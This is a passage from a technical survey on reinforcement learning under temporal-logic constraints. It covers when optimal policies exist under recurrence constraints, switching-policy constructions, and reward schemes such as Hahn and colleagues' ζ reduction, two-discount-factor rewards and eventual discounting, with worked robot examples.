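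The agent can get a reward arbitrarily close to 10 by waiting longer, so 10 is the supremum over satisfying policies, but no satisfying policy attains it. To satisfy the constraint, the agent must go at some step with positive probability, and going after k stays forfeits 10 · 0.9ᵏ, which is positive for every k. Memory and randomization do not help. Lowering the threshold to any q > 0 does not help either, because the agent must still go in some runs and the supremum is still 10.

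The same problem arises even without an irreversible action like "go". Suppose the robot starts in the hall and earns 1 for each step it waits there and 0 for every other action. A trip to the charger and back that starts at step k reduces its discounted return by 1.9 · 0.9ᵏ. If it drives to the charger with probability 0.01 at each step in the hall and always comes straight back, it earns 9.81 on average and reaches the charger once every 101 steps on average. With probability 0.001, it earns 9.98 and the average gap is 1,001 steps. The robot always earns a little more by visiting less often, but it breaks the rule if it stops visiting altogether.

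Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, had found the same effect when the agent only has to reach a target once. In their example, staying has cost 0 and going to the target has cost 1. With discount factor β, an agent that goes with probability δ at each step has an expected discounted cost of δ/(1 − β(1 − δ)). This tends to 0 as δ does, but only an agent that never goes has a cost of exactly 0.

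They add that a charge for staying need not cure the problem. If each stay costs 0.1, an agent that goes after k stays pays

0.1/(1 − β) + βᵏ · (1 − 0.1/(1 − β)).

For β below 0.9, the last bracket is positive, so waiting longer always reduces the cost and no policy is optimal. For β above 0.9, the bracket is negative, and going immediately is optimal. The discount factor alone can therefore determine whether an optimal policy exists.

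### Why the best policy goes missing

Discounted return gives almost no weight to the distant future, while a recurrence constraint depends only on the distant future. As k grows, the policy "go after k stays" approaches "always stay", and its return converges to 10, the return of "always stay". But the policy satisfies the constraint with probability 1 for every finite k, whereas "always stay" satisfies it with probability 0.

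Safety constraints have no such jump, because every violation has a bad prefix. Take a sequence of policies whose returns approach the best possible, each with a violation probability of at most d. Since there are finitely many actions, some subsequence has choices that converge after every finite history, and this defines a limit policy with the best possible return. For each n, the limit policy's probability of producing a bad prefix within n steps is at most d, because it is the limit of numbers no larger than d. Since this holds for every n, the total violation probability is also at most d. Every feasible safety constraint therefore has an optimal policy, at any threshold.

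The same argument fails for "eventually reach g", since policies that all reach g with certainty can converge to one that never does. For a co-safety constraint, the satisfaction probability can be written as an expected sum of undiscounted rewards, but combining that sum with a discounted objective means a policy can again gain by postponing satisfaction. An ordinary constrained MDP avoids this by discounting the cost along with the reward.

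For safety with probability 1, Zeitler and colleagues cite a stronger result by Miller and colleagues: some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Deleting every action that might lead to a state from which the agent can no longer stay safe with probability 1 reduces the problem to an unconstrained discounted MDP.

### Coming within ε of the best reward

For recurrence, Zeitler and colleagues prove that near-optimal policies exist, though not necessarily an optimal one. If at least one policy satisfies the constraint with probability 1, then for every ε > 0 there is a deterministic finite-memory policy that also does so and earns within ε of the supremum.

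Their proof builds the policy by switching between two others:

1. Let W be the set of states from which some policy satisfies the constraint with probability 1. Delete every state outside W and every action that might lead out of W. A satisfying policy almost surely never leaves W, so this step removes nothing that such a policy could use.
2. In what remains, find the policy σ_r with the highest discounted reward, ignoring the constraint. No satisfying policy can earn more than σ_r.
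3. Find a deterministic stationary policy σ_g that satisfies the constraint with probability 1 from every state in W.
4. Follow σ_r for k steps and σ_g from then on.

The combined policy satisfies the constraint because the first k steps keep the agent inside W and have no other bearing on what recurs. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the switch forfeits at most r_max · γᵏ/(1 − γ). (The printed proof has k + 1 in the exponent and reverses the inequality for choosing k.) To come within ε, the agent needs

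k ≥ log(r_max / (ε(1 − γ))) / log(1/γ).

For γ = 0.9, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.05, this gives k = 51. For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and a maximum conceivable return of 100, it gives k = 688.

A policy built this way may earn no reward after step k. In the hall, σ_r waits and σ_g can be "always drive, always leave", so the robot works for 51 steps and then shuttles forever without doing any more work. The policy's discounted value is still within 0.05 of the supremum, so a discounted objective can't be relied on to distinguish it from a policy that keeps both working and recharging.

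Zeitler and colleagues also show that for every ε there is a stationary policy, generally a randomized one, with the same two guarantees, so an agent that may randomize needs no memory. They derive this policy from the occupancy measure of the switching policy, as in the linear program for discounted constrained MDPs. The two policies then have the same occupancy measure, and so the same return for every reward function. Equal occupancy measures do not in general imply equal satisfaction probabilities, so they prove separately that the stationary policy satisfies the constraint. Suppose the stationary policy could get trapped, with positive probability, in an end component with no accepting state. In each state of that component, the switching policy takes only actions that the stationary policy also takes there, and these all stay inside the component. The switching policy would then get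 trapped too, which contradicts the fact that it satisfies the constraint with probability 1.

In the two-action example, converting "go after 50 stays" in this way gives a memoryless policy that goes with probability about 0.0005 at each step. Both policies earn the same discounted reward, 9.95, but the memoryless one takes about 1,930 steps on average to go, instead of 50.

Savas and colleagues get near-optimal stationary policies for reachability more directly. They delete the actions that lower the maximum probability of reaching the target, find the lowest-cost policy that uses only the remaining actions, and then shift a small probability onto each remaining action that this policy never takes. These random steps prevent the agent from forever avoiding a target it can still reach. This also works for recurrence. From every state in W, the actions left after the first step of the switching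 proof can lead to an accepting state, so a policy that gives each of them positive probability visits accepting states infinitely often with probability 1.

When the transition table is known, all these steps take polynomial time. Zeitler and colleagues' algorithm either returns an ε-optimal policy or reports that no policy satisfies the constraint with probability 1. Using a limit-deterministic automaton, it extends to every omega-regular property and runs in time polynomial in the size of the product. For a learner that does not have the table, they also turn the problem into one with an ordinary reward. That method belongs with those for neural-network policies.

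Randomness or memory is necessary here. In the two-action example, the only deterministic stationary policy that satisfies the constraint goes at once and earns 0. Finding the best deterministic stationary policy is also hard in general. Savas and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a policy can reach the target with maximum probability at a discounted cost below a given bound.

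### Telling whether an optimal policy exists

The switching proof shows that the supremum under the constraint equals the best unconstrained reward inside W. A recurrence constraint with probability 1 therefore lowers the achievable reward only by ruling out moves that might leave W, which is a safety requirement. The additional requirement to keep visiting accepting states affects only whether some policy attains the supremum.

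A policy attains the supremum exactly when it takes only actions that are optimal for discounted reward inside W. An optimal policy therefore exists exactly when the agent can satisfy the constraint with probability 1 using only those actions. If one exists, there is also a deterministic stationary one, because such policies are always sufficient for a Büchi condition in the product. Savas and colleagues likewise give an efficiently checkable, necessary and sufficient condition for their reachability problem.

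In the two-action example, "stay" is the only optimal action, and deleting "go" makes the constraint impossible to satisfy. Suppose instead that the accepting state gives reward r per step. Going at once then has a discounted return of 0.9 · r/0.1 = 9r, so "go" is optimal whenever r is at least 10/9, or about 1.11. For these values of r, going immediately is an optimal policy that also satisfies the constraint.

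### Neighboring problems with the same gap

An optimal policy may still not exist when a long-run average replaces discounted reward. Voloshin and colleagues describe a component with a short loop of two steps, each costing 4, and a longer loop of three steps that cost 7, 7 and 4. Only the long loop passes through the accepting state. An agent that takes the long loop with probability η each time around has an average cost of (8 + 10η)/(2 + η). That is 5.2 for η = ½ (the paper has 5, because it averages the two loops without weighting them by length) and 4.03 for η = 0.01. The average approaches 4 as η shrinks but reaches it only at η = 0, where the agent never visits the accepting state. Voloshin and colleagues seek the lowest-cost policy among those that maximize the probability of satisfying the constraint, but no stationary policy achieves that minimum here.

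With unlimited memory the agent can achieve an average cost of exactly 4. It takes the long loop on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which satisfies the constraint because the detours never stop, and they become rare enough that they don't affect the long-run average. No such policy exists under discounting, because every detour raises the discounted cost. Finite memory is not enough to reach 4 either. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (2010) proves that if a deterministic finite-memory policy is optimal for this kind of average-reward problem, then some deterministic stationary policy is too. In Voloshin and colleagues' component, the stationary choices are the short loop, which violates the constraint, and the long loop, which costs 6. Kazemi and colleagues accordingly guarantee only that, among policies that maximize the probability of satisfying an absolute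 liveness property, a stationary one comes within ε of the best average reward.

Zeitler and colleagues' finite-memory result also depends on the phrase "with probability 1", which ignores events of probability zero. An agent that goes with probability 0.01 at each step could stay forever, but the probability of that is 0. *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (2016) instead requires the rule to hold on every possible run. The rule there is a parity condition, which gives each state a number and accepts a run depending on whether the deciding number, among those that occur infinitely often, is even or odd. The paper constructs an MDP where no policy is optimal and even coming within ε of the lowest cost requires infinite memory.

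### Trading one recurrence against another

When the objective is also a recurrence probability, postponement gains nothing, because both quantities depend on where the run ends up. Wagner and colleagues show that an optimal policy exists whenever some policy meets the constraint, and they give two examples of why it may have to be of an unusual kind.

In the first, the agent makes a single choice. Action a is always safe and reaches the target with probability 0.5. Action b is more likely to reach the target safely, but it ends in an unsafe state with probability 0.4. The objective is to reach the target, and the constraint is to stay safe with probability at least 0.9. Always choosing b breaks the constraint, and always choosing a leaves the permitted risk unused. The optimal policy chooses b with probability ¼, which brings the risk to exactly 0.1. No deterministic policy is optimal here,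 although a single omega-regular objective without constraints always has an optimal deterministic policy.

The robot faces the same choice in the loading bay if it may enter the zone on at most 5% of runs. The ramp carries a 10% risk of entering the zone and the stairs carry none, so a robot that chooses between them by a fair coin toss enters the zone on exactly 5% of runs and succeeds with probability 0.85.

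Randomized stationary policies also fail in the second example. The starting state carries a star. Action a keeps the agent there, and action b takes it away from the star for good. The objective is to see the star infinitely often, and the constraint is to see it only finitely often with probability at least 0.9. A stationary policy that never chooses b violates the constraint. If the policy instead chooses b with any fixed positive probability at each step, the agent eventually leaves with probability 1, so the objective is met with probability 0.

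The solution is to toss the coin only once. The agent commits to a forever with probability 0.1 and to b with probability 0.9. This mixture satisfies the constraint exactly and achieves the objective with probability 0.1.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that solving constrained discounted problems with γ ever closer to 1 need not lead to the right policy, because those problems always have stationary solutions. In the star example, suppose the designer requires 90% of the discounted time to fall after the departure. A stationary agent achieves this by choosing b with probability 9(1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.09 for γ = 0.99 and 0.009 for γ = 0.999. However close γ is to 1, each of these policies spends 10% of the discounted time before the departure and 90% after it, but has probability 0 of seeing the star infinitely often.

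### Two policies and one bit

Wagner and colleagues show that mixtures are always enough by returning to the smaller MDP in which each maximal end component is a single state. There, committing to stay in a component has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the component contains states from both target sets, only from F (the states labelled f), only from F′ (those labelled f′), or from neither. Any policy in the original MDP, however much memory it uses, takes each exit some expected number of times and finally settles in each component with some probability. These numbers satisfy linear flow equations, and they define a stationary policy in the smaller MDP that does at least as well on both conditions.

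Each policy in the smaller MDP gives a point whose coordinates are its probabilities of satisfying the two conditions. These points fill a polygon, including its edges, and the corners correspond to deterministic stationary policies. The constraint cuts the polygon along a straight line, so the best remaining point is either a corner of the original polygon or a point on an edge between two of its corners. Drawing one of the two corner policies at random, with suitable probabilities, reaches any point on that edge. Because the polygon includes its edges, the supremum is always attained.

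In the original MDP, a policy that settles in a component can visit every state in it infinitely often by choosing uniformly among the actions allowed there. An optimal policy is therefore a mixture of two randomized stationary policies.

The agent can replace the randomization inside components with one bit of memory. Randomization matters there when a component contains states from both F and F′ but none that belongs to both. The robot that must walk between an office and a coffee room forever is an example. The bit records which set the agent visited last. It becomes 0 when the agent enters F, becomes 1 when the agent enters a state that is only in F′, and otherwise keeps its value. When the bit is 0, the agent takes a shortest path towards F′, and when it is 1, towards F. If some state belongs to both sets, the agent can keep returning to it and doesn't need the bit.

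With this bit in the state, a mixture of two deterministic stationary policies is optimal. The agent picks one of the two at random at the start and must remember its choice as well as the bit. If the constraint must hold with probability 1, one such policy is enough.

| Problem | Policies that suffice |
|---|---|
| Discounted reward, limits on discounted costs | Randomized stationary |
| Discounted reward, safety with probability 1 | Deterministic stationary |
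| Discounted reward, recurrence with probability 1 | Possibly no optimum; within ε, randomized stationary or deterministic with finite memory |
| One recurrence condition, no constraint | Deterministic stationary |
| Reaching one absorbing set, with a threshold for reaching another | Mixture of two deterministic stationary |
| One recurrence condition, with a threshold for another | Mixture of two randomized stationary, or of two deterministic stationary with the extra bit |
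| One recurrence condition, another with probability 1 | Randomized stationary, or deterministic with memory |

Under the optimal mixture in the star example, nine agents in ten leave the star immediately and never return, and the tenth never leaves. A designer who wants each agent to divide its time between two tasks has to write that requirement into the formula, because a bound on the probability of satisfaction does not express it.

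## Rewarding visits to accepting states

No running reward equals the satisfaction probability of GFc under every policy, but a learner needs only a reward whose best policies also maximize that probability. The obvious candidate is a reward for visiting accepting states. Whether it works depends on the discounting, even when the agent's only aim is to satisfy the formula.

### Reaching a goal once

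The simplest case is a co-safety property such as Fg. With discounting, a reward of 1 for first reaching g at step n contributes γⁿ to the return. Suppose a short route reaches g in 5 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a pit, while a long route always reaches g in 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, the expected return is 0.9 · 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.86 for the short route and 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 for the long one. An agent that maximizes this return takes the short route and fails on one run in ten, although the long route always succeeds.

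In general, the agent prefers a route of m steps with success probability p to a route of n steps that is certain to succeed whenever p > γⁿ⁻ᵐ. In the example, this holds for every γ below about 0.993. For any fixed γ, the agent will take the risk if the safe route is long enough. To avoid a 10% risk of failure, it will accept up to 10 extra steps at γ = 0.99 and up to 105 at γ = 0.999. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a patrolling robot that risks needing a repair to shorten its rounds. They attribute this error to the difference between maximizing expected reward and maximizing the probability that the reward is positive.

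In a finite MDP, a large enough γ solves the problem. There are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and the discounted return of each one approaches its probability of reaching g as γ approaches 1. When γ is above some threshold, the policy with the highest return therefore also has the highest probability of reaching g. The threshold depends on the lengths and risks of the routes to g, which a learner does not know in advance.

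### A reward for every accepting visit

For a Büchi condition, the designer can give a reward of 1 at every visit to an accepting state and discount by γ at every step. Here a larger γ can make things worse. In their 2023 paper, Voloshin and colleagues show this with an agent that makes a single choice. Action A leads to an accepting state with certainty, and the agent then returns to it every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent visits at every step, and otherwise to a sink. Counting from the first visit, the expected returns are:

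- A: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)
- B: α · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.8, A returns about 50 and B returns 80. The agent chooses B and fails on one run in five, although A never fails.

Because 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), B has the higher return exactly when

α > 1/(1 + γ).

The agent prefers B when α exceeds a threshold that depends on γ. Voloshin and colleagues give this threshold as ½ for every γ, but it only approaches ½ as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.5 the threshold is ⅔, so an agent facing α = 0.6 correctly chooses A. For α = 0.8, the agent chooses A whenever γ is below 0.25.

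A small γ doesn't solve the problem, because it discounts a later first visit too heavily. At γ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, A returns 1.04 and B returns 1. If A took one step longer to reach its accepting state, its return would fall to 0.21, below B's. For every γ between 0 and 1, some α below 1 makes the agent prefer the action that can fail, so Voloshin and colleagues' conclusion that no discount factor is safe still holds after the correction.

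The return depends on how often the agent visits accepting states, but the Büchi condition requires only that the visits never stop. As γ approaches 1, (1 − γ) times the return approaches the average reward, which here is the expected fraction of time spent in accepting states. That fraction is ½ for A and α for B. If A's visits came every k steps, the threshold for α would be 1/(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹), which approaches 1/k. Hahn and colleagues compared a policy that is certain to make an accepting move every ten steps with one that has a 50% chance of making an accepting move at every step and a 50% chance of never making one. With γ = 0.99, the first policy has an expected return of about 10.5 and the second has 50.

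### Rewards built from Rabin pairs

The earliest attempts to derive rewards from an automaton had this problem and another one. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues translated the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. They defined a reward function for each pair of sets in its acceptance condition, which penalizes moves that should happen only finitely often and rewards moves that should happen infinitely often. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, at least one of these functions leads to such a policy, provided that the penalty is large enough relative to the reward and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

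Hahn and colleagues disproved the claim in 2018 with a grid of four cells. A robot starts in one corner and has to settle forever in either of the two neighboring cells, labelled g₀ and g₁, without entering the opposite corner, labelled b. The action "rest" keeps it where it is, and "go" takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The robot can satisfy the formula with certainty by going once and then resting wherever it lands.

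Each Rabin pair, however, covers only one of the two goals. If the robot is rewarded for settling in g₀, it does better to go again when it lands in g₁, although this may take it to b. The optimal policy for this reward reaches g₀ with probability 1/(2 − p), and the optimal policy for the g₁ reward reaches g₁ with probability 1/(1 + p). When p = ½, both probabilities are ⅔, so the robot enters the forbidden cell on a third of its runs whichever pair the designer chooses.

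A Büchi automaton avoids the choice between pairs, but a constant reward with a single discount factor still favors frequent visits. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) lists a method of this kind by Hasanbeig and colleagues among the flawed early proposals. Hahn and colleagues illustrate the flaw with the formula G¬b ∧ GFg, which has the same form as the robot's rule about the zone and the charger.

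### Ending the run at random

To remove the effect of frequency, Hahn and colleagues turn the recurrence problem into a reachability problem. They modify the product MDP as follows:

1. Add a new state t, the target.
2. Choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent makes an accepting move, send it to t with probability 1 − ζ, and multiply the probabilities of the usual outcomes by ζ.
3. Maximize the probability of reaching t.

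They mark moves as accepting rather than states. In a product with accepting states, the accepting moves are the ones that leave those states.

A run that satisfies the Büchi condition has infinitely many chances to reach t. The probability of missing the first n chances is ζⁿ, which tends to 0, so the run reaches t with probability 1 however far apart the chances are. In the two-action example, A therefore scores 1 and B scores α for every ζ, so the agent chooses A.

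The score can still be too high for a policy that makes some accepting moves and then fails. A run with exactly k such moves reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). Let f be the expected number of accepting moves that a stationary policy π makes before it settles into the states it will revisit forever. Then

Pr_π(φ) ≤ Pr_π(reach t) ≤ Pr_π(φ) + (1 − ζ) · f.

If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ works, because only such policies reach t with probability 1. Otherwise ζ has to be close enough to 1. Among deterministic stationary policies, let δ be the gap between the highest and next-highest satisfaction probabilities, and let f_max be the largest f. If (1 − ζ) · f_max < δ, the error is too small for a policy with a lower satisfaction probability to have the highest probability of reaching t, so a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching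 t also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula.

Suppose the robot must choose between two chargers. It reaches the good charger with probability 0.8 and can then use it forever; otherwise it gets stuck in the store room. For the bad charger, every trip ends in the zone with probability r. Choosing the bad charger satisfies the formula with probability 0, but the robot makes (1 − r)/r successful trips on average before it fails. Its probability of reaching t is

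(1 − r)(1 − ζ) / (1 − (1 − r)ζ),

which is below 0.8 only if 1 − ζ < 4r/(1 − r).

| Risk per trip, r | Score of the bad charger at ζ = 0.99 | ζ needed to prefer the good charger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | above 0.556 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | above 0.960 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | above 0.9960 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | above 0.9996 |

The safer each trip to the bad charger is, the closer ζ must be to 1 for the robot to avoid it. With ζ = 0.99 and a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure per trip, the robot chooses the bad charger, even though it is certain to fail there eventually.

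Hahn and colleagues tested the construction with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state and updates the estimates from experience. Q-learning is model-free, meaning it never estimates the transition probabilities. In all 21 test environments, the largest with 122 states, a model checker with access to the full table of transition probabilities confirmed the maximum satisfaction probability the learner had found. That maximum was 1 in 19 of the environments, where the theory permits any ζ, so the tests provide little evidence about how to choose ζ when the maximum is below 1.

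Even when the maximum is 1, a small ζ can cause numerical problems. One test environment had two chains of states. The first was full of accepting moves but ended in a component without any, and the second had none until it reached an accepting component. In theory, the second chain has the higher score for every ζ, but at low values the two scores were so close that the software treated them as equal and chose at random, which satisfied the formula half the time. As ζ increased, the satisfaction probability jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimate for the first chain fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

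The software randomizes between tied actions because, without discounting, delay doesn't lower an action's value. If a state has one action that makes an accepting move and another that does nothing, both have value 1, since the agent can do nothing once and still succeed later. A deterministic policy that always picked the idle action would fail, but choosing at random makes the accepting move recur with probability 1.

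### Making the reward arrive sooner

When ζ is close to 1, the agent waits a long time for its only reward. On a successful run it needs 1/(1 − ζ) accepting moves on average, which is 100 at ζ = 0.99 and 10,000 at ζ = 0.9999. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), Hahn, Perez and colleagues shorten the wait by giving the agent a reward of 1 at every accepting move, whether or not it then goes to t.

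This does not change which policies are best. Every accepting move leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent can reach t only once, so the probability of reaching t is (1 − ζ) times the expected number of accepting moves. The new expected reward is therefore the old one divided by 1 − ζ.

The designer can also remove t and discount the rewards instead. The probability that the agent has not yet gone to t after i accepting moves is ζⁱ, so a reward of ζⁱ for the next accepting move gives the same expected total. The reward shrinks with each accepting move but not with the time between accepting moves, which is the idea behind eventual discounting.

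### Two discount factors

In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) object to learning without discounting because Q-learning may settle on the wrong values. In the store room, for example, any value satisfies the undiscounted equation, so if every estimate starts at 1, the learner never discovers that the true value is 0. Xuan and colleagues point out that such a dead end could keep a value of 2 and so look better than an accepting state worth 1. They prove that the correct values are the only solution once every state in a component without accepting states has value 0.

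Starting all estimates at 0 meets this requirement when the policy is fixed and the model is known. Xuan and Wang (2024) prove in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* that repeated updates then converge to the right values. The rate they guarantee can be extremely slow because it depends on the smallest transition probability raised to the power of the number of undiscounted states that are not dead ends. With five such states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99 at accepting states, the error bound shrinks by one part in ten million every six updates.

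A learner that improves its policy from samples can settle on a bad policy even if its estimates start at 0. Suppose the robot could also wait in the loading bay. Undiscounted Q-learning moves the estimate for waiting towards the highest estimate in the bay, so it can never fall. After a lucky series of trips up the ramp, the ramp's estimate may exceed its true value of 0.9, and the estimate for waiting rises with it. When the ramp's estimate falls back, the estimate for waiting stays up, and the robot waits forever.

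Bozkurt and colleagues therefore discount at every step, but by different amounts:

| State | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| Any other | 0 | γ |

Each reward is multiplied by the discount factors of all the states visited before it. If γ were exactly 1, a run with infinitely many accepting visits would collect (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, however long the gaps. Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ below 1, so that Q-learning converges to a unique solution, and let both factors approach 1 in such a way that

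(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0.

One rule that meets this condition is γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ), which pairs γ = 0.9999 with γ_B = 0.99.

A single loop shows what the condition does. If the agent visits an accepting state once every n steps, its value at that state is

(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B · γⁿ⁻¹).

When both factors are close to 1, this is approximately 1/(1 + (n − 1)(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)). With equal factors it approaches 1/n, which again favours frequent visits. Under Bozkurt and colleagues' condition it approaches 1 for every n, because the loss between visits becomes negligible compared with the loss at each visit.

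Their experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these values, A scores about 0.999 in the two-action example and B scores 0.8, so the agent correctly chooses A. But a loop that takes 1,000 steps scores only 0.50 instead of 1. An agent would reject that loop in favor of an action with a 60% chance of reaching an accepting state that it can visit at every step.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, for every fixed policy, the value of each state converges to the satisfaction probability from that state as γ approaches 1. They define d_min as the smallest positive difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two deterministic stationary policies from the same state. When γ is close enough to 1 that every value is within d_min/2 of the corresponding probability, a policy with a lower satisfaction probability than another cannot have the highest value. Therefore, for all γ above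 some threshold γ′ < 1, every policy that is optimal for the reward also maximizes the satisfaction probability.

In one of their tests, a robot on a grid slipped sideways on 20% of its moves and had to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one. The shortest route carried a 20% risk. After 100,000 episodes, Q-learning had found a longer route that reached a safe cell with probability 1. In another test, a robot repeatedly checked on a baby and returned to its charger, with further rules if the baby woke up. The automaton for this task had 47 states and the product had 940.

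Hahn and colleagues' 2020 construction needs only one parameter, and long gaps between accepting visits do not lower its values, but its undiscounted steps allow false solutions. Bozkurt and colleagues' method removes the false solutions with an extra discount, but this discount undervalues loops with long gaps between accepting visits.

### How close to 1 is close enough

The ζ construction requires a bound f_max on the number of accepting moves a policy can make before it fails, and a bound on the gap δ between the best policy and the next best. A designer who accepts any policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best can ignore δ and choose ζ so that (1 − ζ) · f_max ≤ ε, but still needs to know f_max.

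The method with two discount factors also overvalues accepting visits on runs that later fail, so γ_B has to be as close to 1 as ζ would have to be. With γ_B = 0.99, the bad charger again scores about 0.91 when the risk per trip is one in a thousand. γ must also suit the time the agent takes to reach an accepting end component and the average gap between accepting visits there. Slow loops raise γ′, as do policies with nearly equal satisfaction probabilities, because such policies make d_min small.

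All these quantities depend on the transition probabilities, which a model-free learner does not know. Estimating them from experience does not solve the problem, because a small risk may not appear in the data. If the bad charger's risk is one in a thousand, the robot still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without an accident. Those accident-free trips would look the same if the risk were one in a million, in which case ζ would have to exceed 0.999996, or if there were no risk. More generally, no learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy from a bounded amount of data.

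Setting the parameters very close to 1 as a precaution slows learning. The reward 1 − γ_B at each accepting visit shrinks towards 0, and information about it spreads more slowly through the estimates. With a known model, a fixed policy and γ = 0.99999, Xuan and Wang's bound for the discounted case takes about 230,000 rounds of updates to shrink by a factor of ten. A designer can instead start with smaller values and raise them during training, but cannot tell when the values have passed the threshold if the threshold is unknown.

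## Eventual discounting

Bozkurt and colleagues slightly discount the steps between visits to accepting states, so their method undervalues policies that satisfy the formula but take many steps between visits. Voloshin and colleagues (2023) remove that discount and call the resulting objective eventual discounting. It has one parameter, and they prove a bound on how much satisfaction probability an agent can lose by optimizing this objective.

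### Counting visits instead of steps

The agent receives a reward of 1 at every accepting state and 0 elsewhere. The reward at step i has the weight

Γᵢ = γ(q₀) · γ(q₁) · … · γ(qᵢ₋₁),

where γ(q) equals γ if the automaton state q is accepting and 1 if it is not. Each accepting visit therefore reduces the weight of all later rewards by a factor of γ, and the other steps leave it unchanged.

Suppose the robot reaches its charger at steps 3, 40 and 9,000 and never again. With γ = 0.99, these visits are worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, exactly as much as three visits in a row. In general, a run with n accepting visits is worth

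1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ),

and a run with infinitely many is worth 1/(1 − γ). The times of the visits have dropped out.

Multiplying by 1 − γ gives a score between 0 and 1. A run that satisfies the formula scores 1, and a run that fails after n visits scores 1 − γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, that is 0.01 for one visit, 0.10 for ten, 0.63 for a hundred and 0.99996 for a thousand. Averaging over the runs of a policy π gives

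score(π) = Pr_π(φ) + (1 − Pr_π(φ)) · E[1 − γᴺ | the run fails],

where N is the number of accepting visits. The score is never below the satisfaction probability, and it is above it only because of accepting visits on failing runs.

### How much probability the agent can lose

Let O_π be the expected number of accepting visits on the failing runs of π. Because 1 − e⁻ˣ is at most x, a failing run with n visits scores

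1 − γⁿ = 1 − e^(−n·log(1/γ)) ≤ n · log(1/γ).

Averaging over failing runs gives the lemma of Voloshin and colleagues: the score differs from the satisfaction probability by at most log(1/γ) · O_π.

Their theorem follows by applying the lemma twice. Let π_γ be a policy with the highest score. The score may misjudge both π_γ and the policy that really is best, so the satisfaction probability of π_γ is below the maximum by at most

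2 · log(1/γ) · O_max,

where O_max is the largest O_π of any policy. If O_max is 10, keeping the loss below 0.05 requires log(1/γ) ≤ 0.0025, or γ of at least about 0.9975.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary because the score never underestimates the satisfaction probability. The best policy scores at least its satisfaction probability, and π_γ scores at least as high as the best policy, so only the overestimate for π_γ can cause a loss. The loss is therefore at most log(1/γ) · O_π, where O_π is computed for π_γ. In the example, γ = 0.995 is enough.

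A choice between two policies shows how the method can fail. Policy C makes exactly 100 accepting visits and then always fails. Policy D satisfies the formula with probability 0.5 and otherwise never reaches an accepting state.

| γ | Score of C | Score of D | Agent chooses | Theorem's bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.5 | C | 2.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.5 | D | 0.20 |

At γ = 0.99, the agent chooses a policy that never satisfies the formula. The theorem allows this because its bound on the difference between two probabilities is 2.01, and such a difference can never exceed 1. At γ = 0.999, the bound rules out C, because choosing C would reduce the probability of satisfying the formula by 0.5. The agent chooses D for every γ above 0.9931, but the theorem guarantees this only above 0.9975.

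To use the bound, a designer needs to know that no policy makes more than about 100 visits before failing. After observing 80 visits by policy C, a learner has no evidence yet that C will fail.

Voloshin and colleagues argue that any failing policy the method picks is hard to tell from a successful one. This is fair when the alternative is good. To outscore D, a failing policy needs at least 69 visits at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. But if the best available policy succeeds on only one run in a hundred, its score at γ = 0.99 may be only 0.01, while a policy that visits twice and then fails scores 0.0199. An observer could very quickly tell either of these policies from a successful one.

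### When the largest visit count is infinite

A finite product MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, each with a finite O_π, so O_max is finite if the agent chooses only among these. With randomized policies, O_max can be infinite. Suppose the robot starts in the hall, shuttles to the charger and back, and takes the shortcut on a fraction p of its trips to the charger. It is certain to fail eventually, after about 20/p visits on average, and this average grows without limit as p approaches 0.

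Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that computers have finite precision, so the number of policies on a real machine is finite. This helps little when p is as small as 10⁻¹⁶. The robot then makes about 2 · 10¹⁷ visits before failing, and the theorem would require γ to be within about 10⁻¹⁹ of 1. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent such a γ, because the largest number below 1 is about 10⁻¹⁶ away from it.

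The infinite supremum causes no problem for an agent that finds the exact optimum, because some deterministic stationary policy always has the highest score. An agent that stops slightly short of the optimum has no such guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a robot that never takes the shortcut scores 1 and satisfies the formula with probability 1. A robot that takes it on one trip in 10,000 still scores 0.9995, but satisfies the formula with probability 0. For any γ, taking the shortcut rarely enough brings the score arbitrarily close to 1. A nearly optimal score therefore does not imply a nearly optimal satisfaction probability, which matters for any method that improves a randomized policy gradually and stops when progress slows.

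### The same objective with a random ending

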